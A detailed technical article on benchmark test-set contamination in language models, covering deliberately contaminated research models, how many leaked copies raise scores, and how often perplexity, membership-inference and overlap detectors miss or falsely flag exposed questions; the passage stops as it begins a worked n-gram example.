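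Most researchers who need a contaminated model train an existing model further rather than pretraining one from scratch. Some continue the pretraining of an open model on ordinary text mixed with test items, as Shi and colleagues did with LLaMA 7B. Others fine-tune a model on test items or on facts that reveal the answers, as Singh did. A newer approach adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. For example, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tunes Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on test items, then trains it for up to 156 steps with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

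| Route | Cost | Realism | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model from scratch | High: 1,130 to 7,620 GPU hours per Hubble model at 100 billion tokens | Closest to an accidental leak in pretraining, but the models are small and train on relatively little data | Yes, at double the cost, unless a suitable open model already exists |
| Continued pretraining of an open checkpoint | Low to moderate, depending on the amount of text | Allows larger models, but all the exposure comes late in training | Requires a second copy trained on the same text without the items; the original checkpoint is a rougher substitute |
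| Fine-tuning on test items | Usually the lowest | Resembles a leak into fine-tuning data, with exposure much more concentrated than in pretraining | Easy: fine-tune a second copy without the items |
| Reinforcement learning on test items | Moderate to high, because the model must write many attempts at each question | Resembles the training of reasoning models | Possible, with a second run on different questions |

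The timing of contamination matters because models forget text they saw early in training. In Hubble's timing runs, the final model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left stronger traces than the same number of copies spread over the whole run. A detector tested on a model contaminated through continued pretraining may therefore seem more powerful than it would be if the leak had occurred early in training.

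In reinforcement learning, unlike the other methods, the model trains mostly on its own attempts, and the benchmark may supply only the question and a final answer for checking them. There may then be no fixed solution text to memorize, which is a problem for detectors that look for memorized solutions.

Unless researchers pretrain a model from scratch, the original developer may already have trained it on the benchmark. Researchers can search for the benchmark in the original training data if that data is published, as it is for the OLMo family.

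Whichever route is used, the builder must also choose what form the leak should take. Braun proposes inserting the same items in several forms, including the bare text, the test format with the answer, and a paraphrase by another model. Hubble covers some of these forms with its two WinoGrande formats and its paraphrase models.

### What anyone can download

The *Hubble* release pages offer nearly everything that went into the project:

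- all 23 models in two file formats, with checkpoints from during training;
- the inserted texts and the duplicate count of each one;
- four versions of the training corpus (clean, contaminated for each training length, and paraphrased), with files that give the order in which the models trained on it;
- the code for training the models and testing what they memorized.

Allegro Lab, the research group behind the release, also publishes the optimizer states, which others need to resume training where it stopped. The corpus files may be the most useful part for testing detectors, because researchers can look up when each copy of a question appeared and what text surrounded it, and so trace a surprising result back to the data.

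Bordt and Pawelczyk have published their code, model checkpoints and changes to the training data. They also offer a Python package for running insertion experiments on OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 checkpoints. Braun notes that two older contaminated models by Oren and colleagues, with 124 million and 1.4 billion parameters, are also public, along with the inserted datasets and their duplicate counts.

### Labeling contaminated models

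Once a contaminated model is public, it looks like any other model in an online library. Someone could enter it in a ranking, where its memorized answers would count as ability. Another developer could fine-tune it or train a new model on its output. The test items might then affect the resulting model, even though its name doesn't indicate contamination.

Allegro Lab describes each model on a page called a model card. In the card for *Hubble 1B Standard (100B tokens)*, it rules out production use and general-purpose language modeling. It also tells researchers to distinguish clearly between standard and perturbed models, and asks anyone who releases a model based on Hubble to repeat the warnings.

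The machine-readable tags are less helpful. This card belongs to a clean twin but is tagged "testset-contamination", presumably because that is the research topic. A ranking site that filtered out models with this tag would exclude a model with no inserted test items. The words "standard" and "perturbed" in the models' names are more reliable, but only for someone who knows what they mean.

Warnings also get lost when other people modify the models. *hubble-1b-npo-unlearned* and *hubble-1b-shred* are versions of the contaminated 1-billion-parameter model, the second made with a method from a May 2026 paper. Their cards name the original model in the text, but Hugging Face, which hosts them, reports that the machine-readable metadata is empty or missing, so a program that checks only those fields could not identify the original model.

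The word "unlearned" could be especially misleading here. Both developers tried to make the model forget 268 heavily repeated biographies, not the test sets, so it has presumably kept much of what it memorized from the test sets.

A good label would name the original model and the inserted benchmarks in machine-readable fields, state whether the model is the contaminated one or its clean twin, and link to the list of items with their duplicate counts. Ranking sites could then exclude contaminated models automatically. Researchers who test detectors also need these labels, because if they unknowingly used a contaminated model as a clean comparison, every exposed item that a detector correctly flagged would count as a false positive.

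## How much exposure does it take to raise a score?

A false-negative rate counts every missed item equally, but a miss matters far more when the exposure raised the model's score. If a detector misses an exposure that added ten points, readers will overrate the model, whereas the published score is still accurate if the exposure left the model's answers unchanged.

Suppose that a share f of a benchmark's items leaked, and that the leak raised accuracy by g percentage points on those items and by h points on the rest. The score is then too high by

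f · g + (1 − f) · h.

If a tenth of the items leaked, g is 15 and h is zero, the score is only 1.5 points too high. Researchers can measure both g and h with deliberately contaminated models. Their estimates of g range from below zero to more than 50 points because their experiments differed.

### Copies and model size

One copy of a question with its answer can be enough to raise a score. *Hubble* reports that a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in its models trained on 100 billion tokens. With 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model showed measurable memorization at lower duplicate counts than the 1-billion-parameter model.

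Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, give exact figures for smaller models. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into web text and held back another 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model in the table below trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" after Chinchilla, a model whose developers found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

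| Parameters | Clean questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

They left out single copies because the effect in early trials was often only one or two points, about equal to the margin of error.

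In the table, the larger models also trained on more text. The effect of size was clearer when every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies then added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found the same pattern in machine translation. Training on test sentences together with their translations inflated scores 2.5 times as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion, by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training on only the source sentences or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects.

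Multiple-choice questions are easy to contaminate, because the model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems for which the model must write out a solution. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. Accuracy stayed near that of the clean models up to about 10 copies, then jumped to almost perfect near 100.

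The score rises so suddenly because a small gain in certainty per token greatly increases the chance of reproducing a whole solution. By a rough calculation, a model that gives each token of a memorized 200-token solution a probability of 0.99 will reproduce the whole solution about 13% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it will succeed about 82% of the time. For the same reason, the score can drop sharply when a model picks tokens more randomly. In their main tests, Schaeffer and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0, so the models always chose the most likely token. When they raised it to 1, accuracy fell by a factor of about 2 at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination.

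The loss on the test set fell much earlier than accuracy rose. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss L as a function of training compute C:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

The irreducible error, E(R), is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It fell from 3.594 with no copies of the test set to 0.0347 with 316 copies, a drop in perplexity from about 36 to 1.04. With just one copy, almost every model had a lower loss than the 3.594 that the formula predicts for clean training with unlimited compute.

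That limit is an extrapolation from five very small models, so it deserves little weight. The early drop in loss matters more for judging detectors, because it means a perplexity check could correctly flag an exposure that had not changed the score.

### Copies per training token

A hundred copies of the MATH test set is a lot for models this small. The set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. By comparison, all of Hubble's insertions together made up at most 0.08% of its training text.

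The same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, which researchers call dilution. On nearly every task, memorization in the Hubble models rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was 500 billion tokens than when it was 100 billion. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies gave their 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage after about 5 billion tokens, but no detectable advantage when the run was 37 billion tokens long.

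Models of about 1.5 billion parameters show the trend over a wider range of training set sizes. Four copies added 20 points in a 7-billion-token run and 16 points in a run of about 32 billion tokens, but about one point in Bordt and Pawelczyk's later 210-billion-token experiment. The benchmarks and model designs were not identical, but a difference this large is hard to explain without dilution.

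Larger models memorize more, and longer training dilutes the effect of each copy, so tokens per parameter is a convenient measure of how much a leaked question is likely to matter. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model had about 12 tokens per parameter in the shorter run, whereas Meta's Llama 3 70B had more than 200, so one copy of a question probably matters less in a model like Llama than in Hubble. However, the ratio doesn't fully predict the effect. It was the same for every model in the table above, yet the gain from four copies grew from 6 points to 16. Longer training also dilutes the effect only if the number of copies stays fixed, and a larger crawl of the web may well pick up more copies of a popular benchmark.

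### Forgetting

Dilution works partly because the model forgets. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into just one early stretch of a small model's training, about 2.5 billion tokens long. The model's advantage on these questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then shrank. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model was still more accurate on exposed questions at every duplicate count. After 12.5 billion, the difference had vanished even for questions with 144 copies. This forgetting depended on new text. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage in loss leveled off above zero.

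The effect of contamination also faded in a larger model, but more slowly. Inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. By then, scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were back to normal, while those on HellaSwag and PIQA were still about 2 points too high.

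In Hubble's timing models, memorization similarly rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then decayed. As a result, items inserted only in the first quarter of training showed no detectable memorization by the end.

Both studies found that early exposure matters least, but they disagree about which timing matters most. In Hubble, insertions confined to the last quarter of training left the strongest traces. Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training had a larger effect than those concentrated near the end. This difference may be because they placed copies at random, so few questions would have had all their copies as late as Hubble's did.

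Nobody has repeated these experiments at the scale of a commercial model, so Bordt and colleagues offer an estimate based on weight decay. At every step, the usual training algorithm multiplies all the model's parameters by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. What the model learned at step t₁ therefore directly contributes to its parameters at step t₂ with a weight of

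w = (1 − γλ) multiplied over all the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂.

With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, w falls to 5% after about 100,000 steps. The small model forgot faster than w fell at all four values of λ tested. If the same is true of larger models, OLMo-7B has forgotten roughly the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is only a heuristic, since early text can also influence a model indirectly by changing what it learns later. Even if the estimate is right, a leak in the remaining 90% of Llama's training might have had a lasting effect.

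### Fine-tuning can bring the effect back

An exposure that no longer affects the score may still matter later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated models did about as well as matching models trained without the test sets.

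After both versions were then trained on the benchmarks' separate practice questions, which contained no test items, the contaminated models pulled ahead again, usually by 2 to 4 points. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

The individual gaps are uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 50% accuracy the paper's formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points on the difference between two models, and the formula leaves out random variation between training runs. The result is believable because the gaps agree across models and benchmarks. If it holds up, an auditor who compares only pretrained checkpoints could wrongly dismiss a leak as harmless.

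After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, a smaller advantage also appeared on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of more general learning. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited versions of the leaked GSM8K questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also raise a contaminated model's loss on the test set. They fine-tuned their models on MATH's practice problems. The test loss fell for models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose for those pretrained on more than 10. The heavily contaminated models were apparently losing memorized solutions faster than they were learning mathematics. On altered problems that no model had trained on, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases.

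These results are compatible. Five copies is below Schaeffer's dividing line, and the two teams used different baselines. One compared a contaminated model with its uncontaminated counterpart, while the other compared a model with itself before fine-tuning.

### New formats, new wording and unseen questions

Exposure can also lower a score. When the Hubble team inserted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as sentences, or the reverse, the models did worse on exposed items than on clean ones. For items inserted as questions and tested as sentences, accuracy could fall further as the number of copies rose. The models also did worse on the near-identical partners of exposed sentences, presumably because the partner has the opposite answer.

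Rewording the questions removed the benefit of contamination in two experiments. Hubble's paraphrase models, trained on reworded MMLU questions with their answers, scored no better than chance on the originals. Schaeffer's models solved at most 0.04% of reworded MATH problems, even after training on 316 copies of the originals.

Neither result shows that paraphrased leaks are harmless in stronger models. The clean 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and Schaeffer's clean models could solve almost no MATH problems. Models this weak may be unable to connect a reworded question with the original. But they can learn some things from paraphrases. The larger Hubble paraphrase model could pick out a missing personal detail from a reworded biography 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies.

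Experiments with more capable models suggest the opposite. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on "semantic duplicates", which differ in wording from a test question but require the same solution. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, training on duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the unexposed half. Exact copies had about the same effect. When duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unexposed half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

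In those results, h is as large as g, but in pretraining experiments h is usually close to zero. Hubble's contaminated models gained little or nothing on held-back questions. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on held-back questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean one.

Part of the reason is probably that fine-tuning concentrates the exposure. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out that this gives a less clear picture of leaks scattered through a pretraining corpus. The training examples in the MuSR experiment also included step-by-step reasoning written by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught Olmo how to approach such problems. The size of the effect also varied by benchmark. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added 7 points on unexposed questions and only 2 on exposed ones.

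### Training heavily on test data

Gaperon is a family of French-English models from the French research institute Inria. Its developers made contaminated versions, called Garlic, by mixing benchmark test sets into the last phase of training. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes mixes with up to 75% test data for the 8-billion-parameter model. At the higher percentages, the model made several hundred passes over the test sets.

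The model matched the average score of Qwen2-7B, an existing open model, only once the test data made up 16% of the mix, and even at 75% its lead over comparable models was modest. Above 75%, it memorized the test data so literally that its scores collapsed when the format of a question changed slightly.

Surprisingly, hundreds of passes had less effect than the 144 copies that gave Bordt's small models scores over 95%. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorizing completely, but Bordt's models trained on far larger proportions of ordinary text. A difference in format may be a better explanation. Bordt and colleagues tested their models on exactly the text they had inserted, whereas the Gaperon team shuffled the answer options in some training copies, which makes it harder to memorize a fixed string.

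Results from the released Garlic models again suggest that contamination raises scores more in larger models. Compared with the versions trained without test sets, average scores rose from 58.2 to 58.6 at 1.5 billion parameters, from 67.1 to 70.1 at 8 billion, and from 65.9 to 81.1 at 24 billion. The averages cover different benchmarks at each size, so the comparison across sizes is rough.

Contamination also raised scores on some benchmarks that weren't in the inserted data. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 39.4 to 56.3 with 16% test data, while scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than two points. The model may have learned to handle exam-style questions in general, or picked up relevant facts from the leaked questions.

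Even the 24-billion-parameter Garlic model did not stand out from its competitors. It averaged 81.1, compared with 79.3 for OLMo 2 32B and 82.3 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. An auditor who looked only for implausibly high scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

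## How often do perplexity and membership inference err?

An auditor who can obtain a model's token probabilities can test whether each benchmark question was in the training data, even when the model's overall score looks ordinary. On the contaminated *Hubble* models, detectors that use these probabilities did little better than chance on questions that appeared once in the training data. They almost perfectly separated questions that appeared 64 times from those that never appeared.

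### Five ways to score a text

Write ℓₜ for the log-probability of token t in a text of T tokens. The most common scores all start from these values.

- Loss, L = −(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ, and perplexity, exp(L), rank texts in the same order, so as detectors they are identical. A low value suggests exposure.
- Min-K% Prob is the average of ℓₜ over the K% of tokens with the lowest values. A high value suggests exposure.
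- Min-K%++ does the same with a normalized value, zₜ = (ℓₜ − μₜ) / σₜ. Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability of each.
- The zlib ratio is L divided by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens repetitive text. A low value suggests exposure. Boilerplate compresses well, so the division makes it look less suspicious.
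- The reference score is L_ref − L, where L_ref is the loss of a second model on the same text. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, averaged per token. A high value suggests exposure, because the text is easier for this model than for the other one.

As an invented example, take a five-token text with these probabilities:

| Token | The | heron | ate | the | key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
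| Probability | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| ℓₜ | −0.69 | −4.16 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −3.47 |

The average of ℓₜ is −2.08, so the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8. With K set to 40, Min-K% averages only the two lowest values, for "heron" and "key", and gives −3.81. If every token in another text has a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is also 8, but its Min-K% is −2.08. Perplexity can't distinguish these two texts, but the second text's higher Min-K% score indicates that it is more likely to have been exposed, because none of its tokens has a very low probability.

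Min-K%++ also uses the probabilities of the other tokens that could have come next. Suppose the actual token had a probability of 0.2. If the model spread the remaining 0.8 evenly over nine other tokens, the actual token was its top choice, and zₜ is 2. If the model put the whole 0.8 on one other token, zₜ is −2. Loss and Min-K% give the token the same score in both cases.

In *Min-K%++*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that training tends to make each training example more probable than its close alternatives, even if its absolute probability is low. Their derivation applies to continuous data such as images, and they extend it to text by analogy. Min-K%++ beat Min-K% by 6.2 to 10.5 points of AUROC on WikiMIA, but this is weak evidence about contamination because WikiMIA is split by date.

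### Why predictable text gets flagged

A model's loss on a text depends mostly on the kind of text. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, measured the perplexity of Pythia-6.9B on the first 200 tokens of many documents. The average was 13.2 for YouTube subtitles from the training data and 8.0 for scientific papers that the model had not trained on. A detector that flags low perplexity would therefore tend to flag the clean papers before the exposed subtitles. Within each kind of text, exposure made almost no difference. Clean subtitles averaged 12.7, slightly lower than exposed ones, and exposed papers 7.9.

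Fu and colleagues then deliberately drew the exposed and clean texts from different sources. The AUROC was high when the exposed texts came from the more predictable source and low when they came from the less predictable one.

Each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard text. Even if an auditor chooses a threshold that flags exactly 5% of clean questions, those false positives will mostly be the questions with the most formulaic wording. Deleting every flagged question may then change the benchmark's difficulty.

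Choosing the threshold on one kind of text and using it on another is also risky. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set the threshold with 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, then applied it to excerpts from 100 other books. For nearly 90 of these, the detector flagged more than half of the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but the experiment doesn't show how often the detector would flag an older book that GPT-3 had never trained on, because the only clean books used to set the threshold were new and most of the books tested were older.

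The zlib ratio and the reference score are both meant to correct for predictability. Compression accounts for repeated phrases, but not for how famous a fact is or how easy an argument is to follow. A reference model can account for those, provided it has not trained on the text itself. Shi and colleagues used smaller models from the same family as references, such as LLaMA 7B for LLaMA 65B. The smaller model had trained on much the same data, so the score could detect only the larger model's extra memorization.

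Another correction compares a text with a copy in which synonyms replace some of the words. Fu and colleagues point out that the synonyms may be rarer words, which would make the original look more probable whether or not the model trained on it.

### Results on the Hubble models

The table gives AUROCs for the contaminated Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The clean items are always those with zero copies.

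| Text and detector | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MMLU, Min-K% | 0.529 | 0.626 | 0.854 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MMLU, Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| MMLU, zlib ratio | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Biographies, loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Biographies, Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
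| Book passages, loss | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Book passages, Min-K%++ | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |

On MMLU, Min-K%++ is clearly the best detector up to 16 copies, but at 64 copies and above it does worse than plain loss, which *Hubble* calls surprising. A possible reason is that the formula can give a perfectly memorized text a lower score than a text whose tokens were only the most likely of many options. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.99 and puts the rest on one other token, zₜ is only about 0.1, far below the 2 in the earlier example.

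An auditor usually doesn't know the duplicate count, so can't choose the detector to suit it. On MMLU this matters little, since Min-K%++ scores up to 0.10 higher than loss at low counts and at most 0.014 lower at high ones.

Min-K% hardly differs from loss in these results, which is odd for a score that should ignore most of the text. K may have been set so high that the score covered nearly every token, so it would be unwise to conclude from this table that Min-K% never helps.

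The type of text also matters. At 16 copies, loss has an AUROC of 0.897 on biographies but only 0.732 on passages from little-read books. The biographies contain details such as email addresses and random ID strings, which a model can hardly predict unless it has trained on them, so memorization may lower their loss more. Error rates on books or biographies are therefore a poor guide to error rates on test questions.

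Contamination is harder to detect in smaller models. On the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, Min-K%++'s AUROC on MMLU was 0.522 at 1 copy, 0.556 at 4, 0.681 at 16 and 0.887 at 64.

### Other benchmarks and other training runs

The advantage of Min-K%++ largely disappears on other benchmarks. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, ran the same detectors on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model with three test sets. They also tested a reference score using the model's clean twin, the best reference available.

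| Detector | WinoGrande, 1 copy | WinoGrande, 16 copies | MMLU, 1 copy | MMLU, 16 copies | PopQA, 1 copy | PopQA, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.534 | 0.689 | 0.532 | 0.720 | 0.553 | 0.720 |
| Min-K% | 0.522 | 0.661 | 0.549 | 0.769 | 0.555 | 0.724 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.534 | 0.684 | 0.563 | 0.789 | 0.551 | 0.724 |
| zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.677 | 0.539 | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.700 |
| Clean twin as reference | 0.555 | 0.731 | 0.529 | 0.741 | 0.560 | 0.728 |

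The clean twin is the best reference on WinoGrande and PopQA, but it still reaches only 0.53 to 0.56 at one copy. Comparison with a twin should have removed most of the natural variation in difficulty between questions, so the effect of a single copy on this model must be small even compared with the random differences between two training runs.

The MMLU results from Wei and colleagues are worse than those in the original *Hubble* paper. At 16 copies, loss had an AUROC of 0.857 in *Hubble* and 0.720 in their test, although both papers tested a contaminated model of the same size and training length. Wei and colleagues used only some of the items and may have scored a different part of each question. Whatever the cause, an error rate applies to a particular implementation of a detector, and an auditor who computes the score differently should measure the rate again.

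Detectors sometimes do well even on text that appeared only once in training. Shi and colleagues' contaminated LLaMA 7B trained on most of the inserted questions for one pass, and Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.98 on IMDB film reviews, 0.91 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 0.74 on TruthfulQA. The exposure came at the very end of that model's training, in a small amount of text. The reviews are also long, which gives the detector more tokens to use.

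Detection also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. When Shi and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the AUROC fell to 0.76 on IMDB, 0.64 on BoolQ and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. A researcher could therefore make a detector look strong or weak on the same questions by changing the training settings.

### From AUROC to missed questions

An AUROC doesn't directly give the share of exposed questions that a given threshold will catch. To get a rough idea, suppose that the scores of clean and exposed questions follow two normal curves of equal width, whose centers are d standard deviations apart. Then

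AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and true-positive rate = Φ(d − c),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The constant c is 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%.

For Min-K%++ on MMLU, with the AUROCs from the original *Hubble* paper, this gives:

| Copies | AUROC | Exposed questions caught at 5% false positives | Exposed questions caught at 1% false positives |
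|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 9% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.731 | 22% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.943 | 72% | 46% |
| 64 | 0.994 | 97% | 89% |

Random flagging would catch 5% of the exposed questions at a 5% false-positive rate and 1% at a 1% rate. Even with an AUROC of 0.731, the detector misses more than three quarters of the exposed questions at a 5% false-positive rate.

If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions had leaked, the detector, at a 5% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag about 45 of the 900 clean questions. If each leaked question appeared once in the training data, the detector would also flag about 9 of the leaked questions, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong. If each appeared 16 times, it would flag 72 of the leaked questions, and most flags would be right.

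These rates are only illustrations, because real scores may not follow normal curves. Shi and colleagues report both the AUROC and the measured true-positive rate at 5% false positives, so we can check the conversion against their results. For Min-K%, the converted and measured rates compare as follows.

| Test set | AUROC | Rate predicted by the conversion | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.98 | 90% | 83% |
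| BoolQ | 0.91 | 60% | 55% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.80 | 32% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74 | 23% | 21% |

The conversion was too optimistic every time, and the same was true for perplexity on all four test sets, but it still gets the general size of the problem right. The measured rates are also rough, because each test set has 200 clean questions, so a 5% false-positive rate corresponds to 10 questions.

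The Hubble models have published duplicate counts, so anyone can score the clean questions, find the threshold that flags 5% of them, and count how many exposed questions it also flags.

### Assumptions that fail

Every detector of this kind assumes that exposure leaves a particular trace. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection, sorted the assumptions behind them into eight groups, and concluded that six of the eight can fail. Three of the six concern probability scores:

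- exposed texts have a higher probability than clean ones;
- an exposed text has a much higher probability than a slightly altered version of itself;
- an exposed text has a much higher probability under the suspect model than under another model.

Earlier studies had found cases where each of these failed. Fu and colleagues retested the first, along with two assumptions that other researchers had not checked. One is that a model trained on a text will rank the text's actual tokens among the most likely, and the other is that the model will be more certain about what comes next. They took the exposed texts from the models' training data and the clean ones from held-out portions of the same sources.

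None of the detectors worked well on pretraining data. For Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, the average AUROC over twelve versions of the detectors was between 0.49 and 0.53, depending on the source of the text. Wang and colleagues also found AUROCs close to 0.5 when they compared texts from before and after a training checkpoint. Detection improved only slightly with model size in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), where the AUROC of Min-K% on web pages rose from 0.507 for Pythia-160M to 0.527 for Pythia-12B.

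Results on fine-tuning data varied widely. For BioMistral-NLU-7B, a medical model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.994 on one set of clinical records and 0.589 on another. On the first set, where perplexity was almost perfect, a detector based on the share of tokens among the model's top five predictions had an AUROC of 0.414, which is worse than chance.

On those same records, perplexity's AUROC also rose with the number of tokens scored, from 0.625 over the first 50 to 0.953 over the first 100. Fu and colleagues explain that the early tokens belonged to the prompt, which fine-tuning does not teach the model to predict. An auditor who suspects a leak into fine-tuning data should therefore score the answer as well as the question.

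The 0.994 may partly reflect differences between the training and test texts themselves, because Fu and colleagues used the dataset's own split. A blind baseline would show how much of the result depends on such differences.

Researchers still test new detectors on WikiMIA and MIMIR, despite the known flaws of those datasets. One example is *Gap-K%* (2026), which scores text by the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

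### Do stronger attacks help?

Perplexity and its variants take little compute, so a method that uses more might detect the single copies they miss. Hayes and Shumailov tested this with LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, one of the strongest known membership inference methods.

To apply it, they trained many reference models with the same design as the model under audit, each on a random half of a large pool of web pages. For any given page, about half of the reference models had trained on it and half had not. LiRA compares the two groups' losses with the loss L of the model under audit:

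LiRA score = (probability density of L among exposed models) / (probability density of L among clean models).

A score above 1 favors exposure. This solves the problem of predictable text, since LiRA compares every page only with itself.

Each model under audit trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the attack used 128 reference models.

| Parameters | AUROC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
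| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%. Training repeatedly on the same pages had a larger effect. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

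LiRA's verdicts on individual pages were unstable. For many pages, its chance of correctly identifying them as exposed was close to 50%, and changing the order of the training data could flip the verdict. Half of the pages in the pool were exposed, but even among the 1,000 pages with the highest scores, 287 were clean.

This attack takes too much compute for most audits. Training 128 reference models like the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, even on only 100 billion tokens each, would take about 975,000 GPU hours, nearly five times the compute budget of the entire Hubble project. An auditor could reuse the reference models for every question in a benchmark, but only to test models with a similar design and similar training data, and developers of closed models rarely disclose either.

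Hayes and Shumailov consider their results an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. If they are right, single copies are hard to detect mainly because they leave so little trace, and better formulas for combining token probabilities will bring only limited gains.

Access to a model's internals may not improve detection much. Braun cites an experiment in which a classifier used the internal activations of a deliberately contaminated model. Its AUROC was 0.540 for items with one copy and 0.519 for items with two.

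Even when LiRA identifies a text correctly, the model may not be able to recite it. Hayes and Shumailov gave their model the first 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 highest-scoring pages and measured the probability of the next 50. For the exposed page that was easiest to reproduce, an auditor would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the exact continuation.

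## How often do n-gram and text-completion checks err?

Overlap searches and completion checks look for copied text instead of suspicious probabilities. An overlap search of the training data finds exact copies but misses most reworded ones. A completion check, which has the model finish a question, can miss even exact copies. It also often flags clean questions when the missing part is only a few words long.

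### An n-gram search on one question

Suppose a 17-word test question reads "A baker sells twelve loaves each morning and nine each afternoon. How many loaves in six days?" and the training data contains the sentence "In our town a baker sells twelve loaves each morning, and nine each evening." Whether a search flags the question depends on three settings.

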